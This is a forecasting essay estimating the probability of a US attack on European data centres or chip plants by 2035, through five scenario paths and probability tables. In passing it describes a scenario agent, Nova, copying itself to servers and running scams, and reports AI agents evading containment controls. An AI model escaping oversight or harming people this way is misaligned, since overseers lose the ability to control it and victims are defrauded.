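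### Path A: a dispute over territory or trade

This scenario begins when a US president wants something from a European government and ordinary pressure has failed to get it. The conditions for such disputes already exist. The Guardian's *Europe faces a pincer attack from White House ideologues* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that coercion now drives American policy towards Europe and that Washington treats Europe's need for protection as leverage.

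Several published scenarios about Europe and advanced AI begin with the US threatening to withdraw its AI products. In *White Flag Festival*, by the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, President Trump tells the EU to choose between American and Chinese technology and threatens to cut off American AI products, and the EU gives in. In *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the European Commission's president publicly confirms a secret American AI project during an arms race. Washington threatens to withdraw its AI products from Europe, and European leaders soften their statements.

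The most detailed story is *Europe 2031*, which a group of European AI researchers published in June 2026. In 2030 Berlin blocks an American AI company from buying Germany's largest carmaker, and within 72 hours the White House announces very high tariffs on European cars. Three weeks later the sale goes through as a "partnership". In March 2031 Washington demands that ASML become part of a Dutch-American holding company that would give the United States the final say over output, customers and technology transfer. If the EU refuses, it loses all access to American AI. The Americans also use an AI model to spy on the European leaders during the talks.

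The US does not sabotage a computing site in Europe in any of these three stories. The demand for ASML would not count as an attack either, because no troops take the factory and the threatened action is a legal shut-off. The closest thing to sabotage of a partner is in Clingendael's story, where China controls the software in Russia's automated industries and parts of the Russian power grid stop working when some regions resist China's terms.

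For the dispute to end in an attack, Europe would first have to hold out against a shut-off and probably retaliate. Daan Juijn, who worked on both *Advanced AI* and *Europe 2031*, said that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres on its soil (Schaefer, 2026, *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*). A US president might treat that as an assault on American property and look for a way to hit back. The president would then have to choose force over more sanctions, and a computing site over any other target. The most likely choice would be a covert cyberattack on a European-owned cloud provider or a government data centre, which would spare American companies.

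But secrecy makes sabotage a poor form of pressure. A government can give in only if it knows who is hurting it and what would make them stop. Washington could tell the victim privately, but the victim might make this public. With a legal shut-off, Washington could make the same demand openly. This scenario would therefore most probably stop at a shut-off or earlier, with a deal that both sides could call a success, as over Greenland.

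These three scenarios were meant to alarm Europeans, and they leave Europe helpless without any sabotage. That is some evidence against path A, but not strong evidence, because the scenarios are warnings rather than forecasts and two of them share an author.

### Path B: a European project near superintelligence

The fear behind MAIM could lead to a US attack on Europe only if there were a European AI project worth fearing. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends a "CERN for AI" that might grow into one. European states would govern it jointly, and it would have enough compute to train frontier models. The paper also recommends a high-security data centre under European control. Even if Europe built such a project, the critical moment might not come before 2035. Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier.

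For the US to attack a European AI project, the project would first have to catch up with the American companies, alarm the US government and continue despite American pressure. The president would then have to choose sabotage over stealing the model or negotiating a share in it. The most likely attack is a covert cyber operation against the computers that train the model or their power supply.

The arms-race story by Özcan and colleagues includes an attack of this kind, but on China. In February 2028 an American cyberattack disables much of the power supply of China's main AI site and sets its progress back by a month. China retaliates by disrupting the grids near American data centres, though gas generators limit the harm. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how close a race would have to be for sabotage to seem worthwhile, since a month's delay matters little to a country that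 is already well ahead.

The same authors also describe a future in which AI progress slows down and a European company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders without anyone sabotaging it. About a year later in the story, policymakers and defence analysts have stopped expecting AI to bring a decisive military advantage. This suggests the main reason to doubt path B, which is that slow progress would help Europe catch up but remove the motive to attack it. Fast progress would supply the motive but probably leave Europe further behind. Europe would catch up while the motive remained only if it made a sudden breakthrough during a period of fast progress.

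Path B would therefore most probably stop at its first step, with no European project near the frontier. If one did get there, the result could be a bargain rather than an attack. In one ending of the arms-race story, the United States and China let the EU develop advanced AI on condition that the two countries jointly oversee its supply chains.

### Path C: keeping chip equipment from an enemy

Wartime denial means destroying or removing something valuable so that an enemy cannot use it. It has better historical precedents than either path A or path B, and in some of them the property belonged to a friendly country.

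On 3 July 1940, less than two weeks after France signed an armistice with Germany, British warships fired on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria because Churchill's government feared that Germany would take the ships. According to The National Archives' *Mers-el-Kébir*, the British destroyed or disabled much of the fleet in nine minutes and killed almost 1,300 sailors from a country that had just been their ally. *Legitimising violence in the British attack on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir* (Varley, 2024) points to a precedent in 1807, when the Royal Navy bombarded Copenhagen to keep neutral Denmark's ships from Napoleon.

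The United States planned something similar for the Middle East's oil industry. If the Soviet Union invaded, American and British oil companies would disable or destroy their own facilities, as History News Network's *U.S., Britain Developed Plans to Disable or Destroy Middle Eastern Oil Facilities* explains. The National Security Council's *Demolition and Abandonment of Oil Facilities and Fields in the Middle East* (1948) considered whether to demolish installations and plug wells. President Truman's government adopted a denial policy on 10 January 1949, according to the Department of State's *Seventh Progress Report on NSC-26 Series* (1953), and discussed the plans with Britain in London in September 1952.

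The planners gradually put more weight on preserving the oil. A later National Security Council draft argued that saving the oil for the West's later use mattered more than denying it to the Soviet Union, which probably could not use it in its wider war effort. In 1957 President Eisenhower adopted a policy that emphasised plugging the wells. According to IranWire, American forces would destroy them by "direct action" if Soviet troops seized them, and Washington still did not inform the local governments. The policy survived at least into the Kennedy administration, but nobody carried it out because the Soviet Union never invaded.

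So Washington was prepared to wreck the main industry of friendly countries without asking them, but only if an enemy invaded. The change of policy also suggests that a government that expects to return will try to disable a valuable site rather than destroy it.

Some Americans have made the same argument about Taiwan's chip plants. A 2021 article in a US Army War College journal proposed deterring a Chinese invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's facilities. In 2023 Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, said the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands", according to Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023). He compared such a decision to Churchill's at Mers-el-Kébir. Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later nominated to run Pentagon policy, wrote that year that it would be "insane"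 to let China take TSMC "untouched", as Data Center Dynamics' *Trump's Undersecretary of Defense for Policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be* reports. Neither man held office at the time, so their remarks are evidence of what senior officials might consider rather than of a US decision.

Taiwan's military would not let the US blow up the plants, according to *Taiwan Says Its Military Won't Let the US Blow Up Semiconductor Factories* (DeCamp, 2023), and the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau said China could not run them anyway. TSMC thinks its factories could be disabled much less violently, according to *Former Trump official claims the US would destroy TSMC plants* (Sims). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* rejects the threat altogether.

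In Europe, path C could begin with a Russian invasion of a NATO country. Russian forces would then have to get close to an important plant, which would mean crossing Poland to reach Dresden, and most of Germany as well to reach ASML at Veldhoven. The LUMI supercomputer in eastern Finland is much closer to Russia, but its loss would change little. Washington would have to believe that Russia could use the captured equipment or pass it to China. The host government would also have to refuse to disable the equipment itself, or be unable to.

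If all this happened, the most likely attack would be an open one on ASML's factory, with the US either bombing it or sending troops to remove essential parts. But this scenario would most probably not end in an attack, because a Dutch government facing occupation would have its own reasons to disable the machines and might ask for American help. An operation with Dutch consent would not count as an attack. It would count if the Americans acted without asking, as they did at Vemork in occupied Norway in 1943.

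In peacetime, path C could open if the Dutch government seemed ready to let China buy EUV machines. *Europe 2031* describes this situation. China's offers to Europe begin to mention ASML, and the Pentagon considers losing control of the company as serious as the spread of nuclear weapons. The White House responds with money and then an ultimatum, not sabotage. In reality, Washington could also withhold the lasers that ASML's American division makes, so in peacetime it would most probably go no further than export controls.

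Captured chip equipment is also less useful to an enemy than captured warships. The German navy might have sailed French battleships within months, while whoever seized Veldhoven would still need German optics, American lasers and thousands of cooperative engineers. The United States would also be destroying the only source of machines its own AI industry needs. *Europe 2031* avoids this problem by assuming that Washington and its Taiwanese partners have built up enough EUV machines and servicing skills to manage without ASML for some time. Path C would become more plausible if such a stockpile appeared.

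### Path D: a target that uses European servers

Criminals, terrorists and foreign intelligence services all rent servers in Europe, so the first condition for path D is already met. The 2016 operation against the Islamic State followed this path, but it would not count toward the headline figure because it was a third-party operation.

Such an operation would become a covert attack only if the Americans decided not to involve the host government and deliberately disabled a whole provider or data centre rather than one customer's files. The damage would also have to reach the forecast's threshold. The most likely victim would be a small or medium-sized European hosting company with many criminal customers, since a hyperscaler would usually cooperate.

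Most such cases end when somebody contacts the host country's police. In January 2021 Dutch and German police, working with the FBI and other agencies, took control of Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to break into companies. Some of its main servers were in the Netherlands, and the Dutch police dealt with those themselves. Cooperating also gives American investigators evidence they would lose by wiping the machines.

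An AI system out of control would strain this cooperation further, because it might copy itself faster than officials could consult one another. In another scenario by Özcan and colleagues, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in several countries with weak cybercrime enforcement. It makes about $140,000, mostly through scams. US Cyber Command, the large cloud companies and Nova's developer then shut down the affected infrastructure in several regions at once.

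If some of those servers were in Europe, the need for a US attack would depend largely on who owned them. Amazon could switch off its own machines in Frankfurt without anyone attacking Germany, and OVHcloud could do the same in France. The United States would have a reason to act alone only if a provider refused or nobody could reach it in time. If the United States then deleted only the runaway copies, it would be carrying out a third-party operation. But if a system escaped control inside a European laboratory's own computers, the United States could not destroy it without damaging the laboratory.

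A hasty response could also do more harm than the problem itself. In one ending of the scenario where AI progress slows, hackers compromise thousands of American servers, and the authorities cause billions of dollars of collateral damage as they shut down the infected systems. Even so, disabling an entire European data centre would rarely be the best way to stop criminals or a runaway AI. Both can move to other servers, so the United States would need help from many host countries at once and would have to avoid antagonising them.

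### Path E: an operation that spreads by accident

Path E starts with an American cyber operation against a target outside Europe, for example in Russia or Iran. The software then has to escape from the target's network, reach European sites that run similar equipment, and do damage there.

Stuxnet, which its makers aimed at Iran's uranium plant at Natanz, spread beyond it but did no known damage elsewhere. By late September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran, according to the security company Symantec. It also reached industrial plants in Germany that used Siemens control systems. Its destructive part acted only on equipment arranged like the centrifuges at Natanz.

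Other operations had no such limits. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive software, named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies in many countries and forced the Danish shipping company Maersk to reinstall about 4,000 servers, at a cost of up to $300 million. NotPetya spread partly with a tool stolen from the NSA, so American hacking methods can hurt Europe even when the United States has no part in the attack. In February 2022 a Russian attack on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's armed forces used, also cut the remote connection to some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

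The most likely accident is that a US cyberattack on another target causes an outage at a European data centre or cloud provider that uses the same software. Limits built into the malware would most probably contain the damage, as they did with Stuxnet. The United States has a selfish reason to keep such limits, because malware that spread uncontrolled in Europe would soon reach the American hyperscalers' machines. AI agents may make the limits less dependable. OpenAI's agents got round the controls meant to contain them and reached Hugging Face, and military agents might stray from their target in a similar way.

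The headline figure excludes accidents of this kind. A case is harder to classify if officials know that an operation against Russia will also bring down a service in Finland and go ahead anyway. Investigators could seldom tell from the software alone whether anyone had foreseen the damage. A host government might therefore describe an accident as an attack, or accept an American claim that an attack was an accident.

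### Which paths depend on the next president

Two presidential terms begin within the forecast period, in January 2029 and January 2033. Path A depends most on who wins, because a dispute becomes an attack only if the president is willing to use force against an ally. Franklin (2026) suggests that a successor to Trump might want to rebuild damaged relationships. Such a president could drop territorial demands on the first day in office.

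Other pressures on Europe would probably continue. According to EUISS (2025), the EU's security research institute, the American shift away from Europe began before Trump, though he has accelerated it. In *Europe 2031*, the worst coercion comes between 2029 and 2031, after his current term, and results from the race with China rather than any wish to harm Europe. A new president could therefore make legal shut-offs somewhat less likely and the use of force much less likely.

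Path B depends less on the president's party than on their beliefs about superintelligence. A president who was friendly to Europe but feared losing control of AI might be more dangerous to a European project than one who was hostile to Europe but thought the technology was overrated.

Planning for path C would probably continue under a new president, as the oil policy did from Truman through Eisenhower to Kennedy. But the wartime version also requires a president who would fight for Europe. A president who stood by NATO would probably have Dutch consent, and U.S. forces would be less likely to be near Veldhoven if the president had abandoned the alliance.

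Any administration is likely to carry out operations like those in path D, since both the Obama and Trump administrations did. A president can still change how often these operations happen and how much say the State Department and other agencies have in them, as Trump did when he replaced Obama's rules in 2018. Stricter review would also reduce the risk of path E, because more people would ask where the software might spread.

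## Combining the evidence into a probability

Based on historical rates, the chance of an open attack on a European computing site before 2035 is 0.9 to 1.7 per cent, and the chance of a covert one is about 2 to 5 per cent. Assigning probabilities to the five paths gives a separate estimate, and published forecasts provide a rough check on both.

### Published forecasts

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of a US attack on European computing infrastructure. The closest question is *Will the US attack a NATO country before Russia does?* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. It stood at 20 per cent, on a trading volume of only 145 units. An attack has to be deliberate and cause a death or significant physical destruction, and cyber operations without physical damage count only if they cause more than $5 billion in losses. The market is void if neither the United States nor Russia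 has attacked a NATO member by the end of 2050, so the 20 per cent is the chance that the United States attacks first, given that at least one of them attacks by then.

Turning that into an ordinary probability requires a second forecast. In June 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 51 per cent chance that Russia would attack a European NATO member before 2035. If Russia is four times as likely as the United States to strike first, the chance of an American attack is about 13 per cent. This estimate is crude, since the two questions have different deadlines and the one about the United States also covers Canada and Greenland. It is still close to the 9 per cent that the doubled historical rate gives for an open attack on any European ally.

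Other markets cover conflict between allies more broadly. *Will NATO countries clash with each other before 2027?*, a copy of a Polymarket page, shows that in May 2026 traders gave a 5.7 per cent chance of any use of force between two NATO members' militaries, including those of Greece and Turkey, by the end of the year. Manifold's *Will any Western countries go to war against each other before 2070?*, which mirrors a Metaculus question, stood at 52 per cent in August 2025. If the risk were the same every year, that would imply about a 12 per cent chance of war over the forecast period between any two countries on a list that includes the United States and most of Europe.

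Forecasts about data centres and AI mostly concern attackers other than the United States. Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* stood at 89 per cent in April 2026, but anyone can be the attacker and a foiled attempt can count. Manifold's *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?* requires explosives and stood at 7 per cent in June, with very few traders. In September 2025, Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* gave a 59 per cent chance that any state would threaten or commit aggression before 2030 explicitly because of another state's AI advances. Threats are much more common than attacks, so that figure is weak evidence of how likely sabotage is.

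Professional forecasters have studied other questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* covers only the United States and China. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will a NATO member invoke either Article 4* (2025) concerns sabotage in Europe, with Russia as the background.

Expert surveys also leave the question out. In November 2025, about 620 American officials and specialists rated 30 possible conflicts for *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025). None of the conflicts involved American force against a NATO ally, although Stares criticised the administration for threatening allies. The Greenland crisis broke out about two months later. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke et al., 2026) surveyed 447 experts at about the same time as Stares, and 39 per cent expected the United States to have lost its central role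 in NATO by 2036. Losing that role would weaken one restraint on a US attack, but the experts who expected the loss were not forecasting an attack.

### The five paths in numbers

The forecast period lasts about 8.1 years. If the annual hazard (the chance of an attack in a given year if none has happened before it) is a constant *h*, the chance of at least one attack over the period is 1 − e^(−8.1*h*). A hazard of 0.1 per cent a year gives about 0.8 per cent, and 1 per cent a year gives about 8 per cent. People usually underestimate how fast such risks add up. For example, a 1 per cent annual chance of nuclear war becomes 63 per cent over a century (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*).

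The steps in each path are easier to estimate over the whole period. Each input below is the chance of a step if the earlier ones have happened, averaged over the presidents who might be in office.

| Path and step | Low, central, high (this reference's judgement) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **A. Dispute over territory or trade** | | |
| Another dispute as serious as Greenland | 25%, 50%, 75% | One has just happened, and two presidential terms begin before 2035 |
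| Europe holds out against sanctions or a shut-off | 10%, 20%, 30% | Suez and Greenland both ended in a settlement |
| The president orders force or sabotage | 10%, 20%, 30% | Secrecy makes sabotage a poor way to extract concessions |
| The attack hits computing and does enough harm | 10%, 15%, 20% | One in ten for open attacks, one in five for covert ones |
| *All steps* | *0.03%, 0.3%, 1.4%* | |
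| **B. European project near superintelligence** | | |
| A European-controlled project nears the frontier | 5%, 10%, 20% | European models trail, and Europe has little compute |
| Washington finds it intolerable | 8%, 15%, 30% | Superintelligence may come after 2034, or not bring dominance |
| Washington decides pressure will not stop it in time | 8%, 15%, 30% | The project would probably need American chips |
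| The president orders an attack that counts | 15%, 30%, 60% | Stealing the model may serve better |
| *All steps* | *0.005%, 0.07%, 1.1%* | |
| **C. Wartime denial** | | |
| Russia attacks a European NATO member | 20%, 35%, 50% | The high value is Metaculus' forecast, rounded |
| An important plant is about to fall | 1%, 3%, 10% | Dresden and Veldhoven are far from Russia |
| US forces destroy it without consent | 5%, 10%, 20% | The host would probably disable it or agree |
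| *All steps* | *0.01%, 0.1%, 1%* | |
| **D. Target that uses European servers** | | |
| The US carries out a third-party operation in Europe | 90%, 97%, 99% | It probably did so in 2016, and the rules are now looser |
| It deliberately disables a whole provider without consent | 1%, 3%, 8% | European police usually cooperate |
| The harm passes the threshold | 20%, 30%, 50% | Hosts with many criminal customers tend to be small |
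| *All steps* | *0.2%, 0.9%, 4%* | |
| **E. Accidental spread** | | |
| The US uses destructive malware outside Europe | 50%, 80%, 95% | Stuxnet, and the war with Iran |
| It spreads and does that much harm in Europe | 1%, 3%, 10% | Stuxnet's limits worked, but limits can fail |
| *All steps, outside the headline figure* | *0.5%, 2.4%, 9.5%* | |

A January 2026 Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll, *Americans Oppose Using Military Force to Take Greenland*, found majorities across party lines against invading the island. This is a reason to assign a low probability to the president's decision in path A, though the public would not know about a covert operation beforehand.

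For path B, the forecasting group Sentinel estimated that superintelligence would arrive between 2028 and 2050, with a median of 2039, if nobody deliberately slows AI down and no catastrophe intervenes. By that estimate, the critical moment is more likely to come after 2035 than before.

In path C, the central figure for a Russian attack is below Metaculus' 51 per cent because other forecasts are lower. In the same Metaculus listing, the probability of a war between Russia and NATO without the United States was only 14 per cent, perhaps because fewer events would count as a war than as an attack. The relevant event here is an invasion large enough to threaten industry, so a drone strike on Estonia wouldn't count.

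If paths A to D were independent, the chance that at least one ends in an attack would be one minus the product of the chances that each does not. With the central values, that is 1 − (0.997 × 0.9993 × 0.999 × 0.9913), or 1.3 per cent. The result is 0.2 per cent with every input at its low value and about 7 per cent with every input at its high value. Path D supplies almost two-thirds of the central figure. The most likely attack is therefore one on a European hosting company that a US official thinks has sheltered customers the US government objects to, and it would have little to do with a race for advanced AI.

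### Correcting for shared causes

The steps and the paths aren't independent, because a president who is hostile to Europe would make several of them more likely. Conditional forecasts on Metaculus show how much a shared cause can matter. Forecasters gave about a 10 per cent chance that an attack would destroy semiconductor wafers in Taiwan if China launched a cyberattack on the island's power grid, and about 1 per cent if it did not.

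Suppose there is an even chance that the confrontation with Europe outlasts Trump's term. If it does, the first three steps of path A take their high values, 75, 30 and 30 per cent, which multiply to 6.75 per cent. If his successor repairs relations, they take their low values, 25, 10 and 10 per cent, which multiply to 0.25 per cent. The average of the two products is 3.5 per cent. Multiplying the central values gives only 2 per cent, because it averages the two futures at each step before multiplying. Using 3.5 per cent instead raises the probability of path A, after its last step, from 0.3 to about 0.5 per cent.

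The same hostility might also make the operations in path D more reckless. If the chance of disabling a whole provider were 4 per cent under a hostile president and 2 per cent under a friendly one, the combined chance of an attack would be 2.3 per cent in the hostile future and 0.8 per cent in the friendly one. The average would be 1.6 per cent.

Shared causes can also lower the total, because a future with two attacks counts as only one Yes. The chances are so small that this overlap lowers the total by less than 0.01 percentage points, so the correction inside path A matters far more.

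### Why the historical rates are higher

The historical calculation gives about 3.5 per cent. That is the sum of 0.9 per cent for an open attack, using the Jeffreys prior, and 2.6 per cent for a covert one, assuming each hidden attack has a 3 per cent chance a year of coming to light.

Most of the gap comes from doubling the historical rates to allow for Greenland, looser cyber rules and AI. Without the doubling, the historical rates would give about 2 per cent, close to the 1.6 per cent from the paths. The rest of the gap may come from causes nobody has thought of, which the historical rates include but the list of paths omits. In 2024, for example, few people would have listed a dispute over Greenland.

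The historical figure also depends heavily on its prior, and a sceptic could reasonably choose a lower one. Neither method is clearly better, so the estimates below weight them equally. About a third of path A and all of path C count as open attacks, and the rest as covert.

| Category | From the paths | From history | Estimate by the end of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
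| Covert attack | 1.3% | 2.6% | 2% |
| **Headline: either of these** | **1.6%** | **3.5%** | **2.5%, plausibly 1–7%** |
| Third-party operation | 97% | 64% before allowing for secrecy | Above 95% |
| Broad legal shut-off | Not calculated | Not calculated | 10% |
| Any legal shut-off | Not calculated | Several in the past two years | Almost certain |

The headline estimate of 2.5 per cent is equivalent to a risk of about 0.3 per cent a year. The bottom of the range is close to the estimate from the paths if Trump's successor repairs relations with Europe. The top is the estimate from the paths if every input takes its high value, and the upper ends of the historical ranges add up to nearly the same figure.

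The probabilities would have to be lower on a platform that required public proof for a Yes. If an attack had a 10 per cent chance of being exposed each year, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of a Yes would be roughly 1.3 per cent by the end of 2034 and 2 per cent by the end of 2044.

### Which inputs matter most

The headline probability would be 1.6 per cent using one method alone and 3.5 per cent using the other. The estimates below keep the equal weights and change one assumption at a time.

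| Assumption | Values tried | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| How far recent events raise the historical rates | Not at all, to threefold | 1.8–3.2% |
| How much past sabotage is still secret | None, to half of it forever | 2.1–3.5% |
| Chance that a third-party operation disables a whole provider | 1–8% | 2.3–3.3% |
| Share of covert attacks that hit computing | One in six, to one in four | 2.3–2.9% |
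| All four steps of path B | Low, to high | 2.5–3.1% |

The estimate depends most on how much US relations with Europe have changed since 2025 and how much sabotage remains hidden. Someone who thinks the Greenland threats were only a bargaining move, and that secret sabotage soon becomes public, should put the probability well below 2.5 per cent. A figure above 4 per cent would be defensible for someone who distrusts the public record and sees a lasting break with Europe.

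Raising all four steps of Path B to their high values adds only half a percentage point to the overall probability, so Path B matters less than the attention given to superintelligence might suggest.

### Accuracy over eight years

This forecast covers a longer period than the roughly five years that Philip Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner suggested as the limit for geopolitical forecasts, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020). Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that there is little evidence on the accuracy of longer forecasts, partly because many old ones are too vague to score.

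Some of the best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from Tetlock and colleagues. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and generalists for 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1997 also which would see their borders change. By 2022 they could score all the forecasts. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports each score as the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case that came true than to one that did not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Even on 25-year forecasts of nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Border changes were harder to predict, with a score of 0.86 for five-year forecasts, but no border score fell below 0.75.

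These results are encouraging but apply only partly to an American attack. The researchers chose things that change slowly, but not so rarely that the base rate was close to zero. They also acknowledged small samples and a rushed schedule. The score measures whether forecasters can rank cases by risk, not whether events they call 2 per cent likely happen 2 per cent of the time.

Specialist knowledge may not help much either. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, notes that experts beat other forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and suggests this may be because the nuclear questions were more technical. Whether a president will order an attack on an ally is closer to the border questions.

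Technology forecasts have a worse record. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review in which 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, compared with 14 per cent of longer ones. Path B depends on both a technology forecast and a political forecast being right, so its inputs are the least reliable in the table.

Forecasts of events with almost no precedent may be most useful for showing why people disagree. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) argues this about nuclear war, which has similarly few precedents. If the probability is 2.5 per cent, a forecaster would need about 40 independent questions like this one to expect a single Yes.

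### Errors to look for in other estimates

Vivid stories lead forecasters to overestimate how likely they are. A story with five steps, each with a 70 per cent chance, has only a 17 per cent chance of happening in full. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by splitting a story into so many steps that the product is tiny, since ten even chances multiply to 0.1 per cent. If the estimate changes a lot when someone merges or splits steps without learning anything new, that is a sign of one of these errors.

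How an event is defined can change its estimated probability more than news does. In January 2026, a contract on whether the United States would invade Greenland that year stood at 10 per cent, according to NewsNation's *Will US invade Greenland?* In the same month, a contract on any part of the island joining the United States in some capacity reached 61 per cent, according to Torres (2026), *Greenland Part of US Contract Rises To 61% Record Before Retreating*.

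Deciding what counts as an attack on a data centre is similarly difficult. Manifold traders argued over whether wartime damage to a computing centre at Sharif University in Tehran should settle a question about air strikes on data centres. One objected that strikes in the Russia-Ukraine war had not counted, because the data centres there were among many targets.

People who treat zero past cases as zero risk usually call an event "unthinkable" or leave it off a list, as with the omission of an American threat to an ally from Stares' 30 conflicts. Experts also often overestimate risk. *Five Takeaways From CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) reports that experts rated 28 of the 30 conflicts at 50 per cent or more within a year, including a clash between Russia and NATO in 2026, to which they gave an even chance. Two months earlier, Metaculus forecasters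 had given 7 per cent to a direct conflict between Russia and a NATO member before 2027. Organisers had chosen the 30 conflicts because they seemed plausible, which may have encouraged high answers.

The path calculation is less precise than it looks. The product for path A before correction is exactly 0.3 per cent, but that assumes a 15 per cent chance at the last step. No one can tell a 15 per cent chance from a 20 per cent chance there, and using 20 per cent would raise the product to 0.4 per cent. The headline estimate is better read as "a few per cent" than as a figure accurate to a decimal place.

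It is easy to count the Greenland crisis twice without noticing, because it already appears in both the doubled historical rates and the first step of path A. Averaging the two methods is fine, since each includes the crisis once. Adding path A to the doubled rates would count it twice, and so would raising the final figure because of another article about the crisis in January 2026.

### Signs that should change the estimate

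The sizes below are judgements. They apply to the headline figure of 2.5 per cent unless the table names another.

| Event | Rough effect |
|---|---|
| A president again threatens force against a European ally | Multiply by 1.5 |
| The United States leaves NATO or withdraws most of its forces from Europe | Multiply by 1.5 to 2 |
| Washington cuts a European government off from a hyperscaler, and the dispute lasts for months | Multiply by 1.5 |
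| A European government seizes American-owned data centres or cuts their power | Multiply by 2 |
| Documents prove a past act of American sabotage against an ally | Multiply the covert figure by 2.5 |
| Investigators find American software prepared for sabotage in an ally's infrastructure | Multiply the covert figure by 1.5 |
| A European-controlled laboratory reaches the AI frontier | Add about 0.6 percentage points |
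| Russia invades a NATO country | Add about 0.2 percentage points |
| The State Department and CIA regain their say over cyber operations in allied countries | Multiply the covert figure by 0.8 |
| A new president drops territorial claims and repairs relations | Multiply by 0.6 |
| A year passes without an attack | Subtract about 0.3 percentage points |

Forecasts already exist for some of these events. In April 2026 Polymarket traders gave an 11.7 per cent chance that the United States would leave NATO before 2027, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket prices. Public opinion is one reason to expect the United States to stay. *Strong Bipartisan Support for NATO Ahead of 2026 Summit* (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2026) describes continued backing for the alliance among voters in both parties, despite the quarrels over Iran and Greenland.

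Several of these signs could appear in the same month and have the same cause. A president who left NATO would probably also have threatened an ally and cut off some European services. Multiplying all three effects would give a probability of 8 to 11 per cent, most of it from counting one change of policy three times. A better method is to take the largest effect in full and add only a little for the others, which in this example would give about 5 or 6 per cent.
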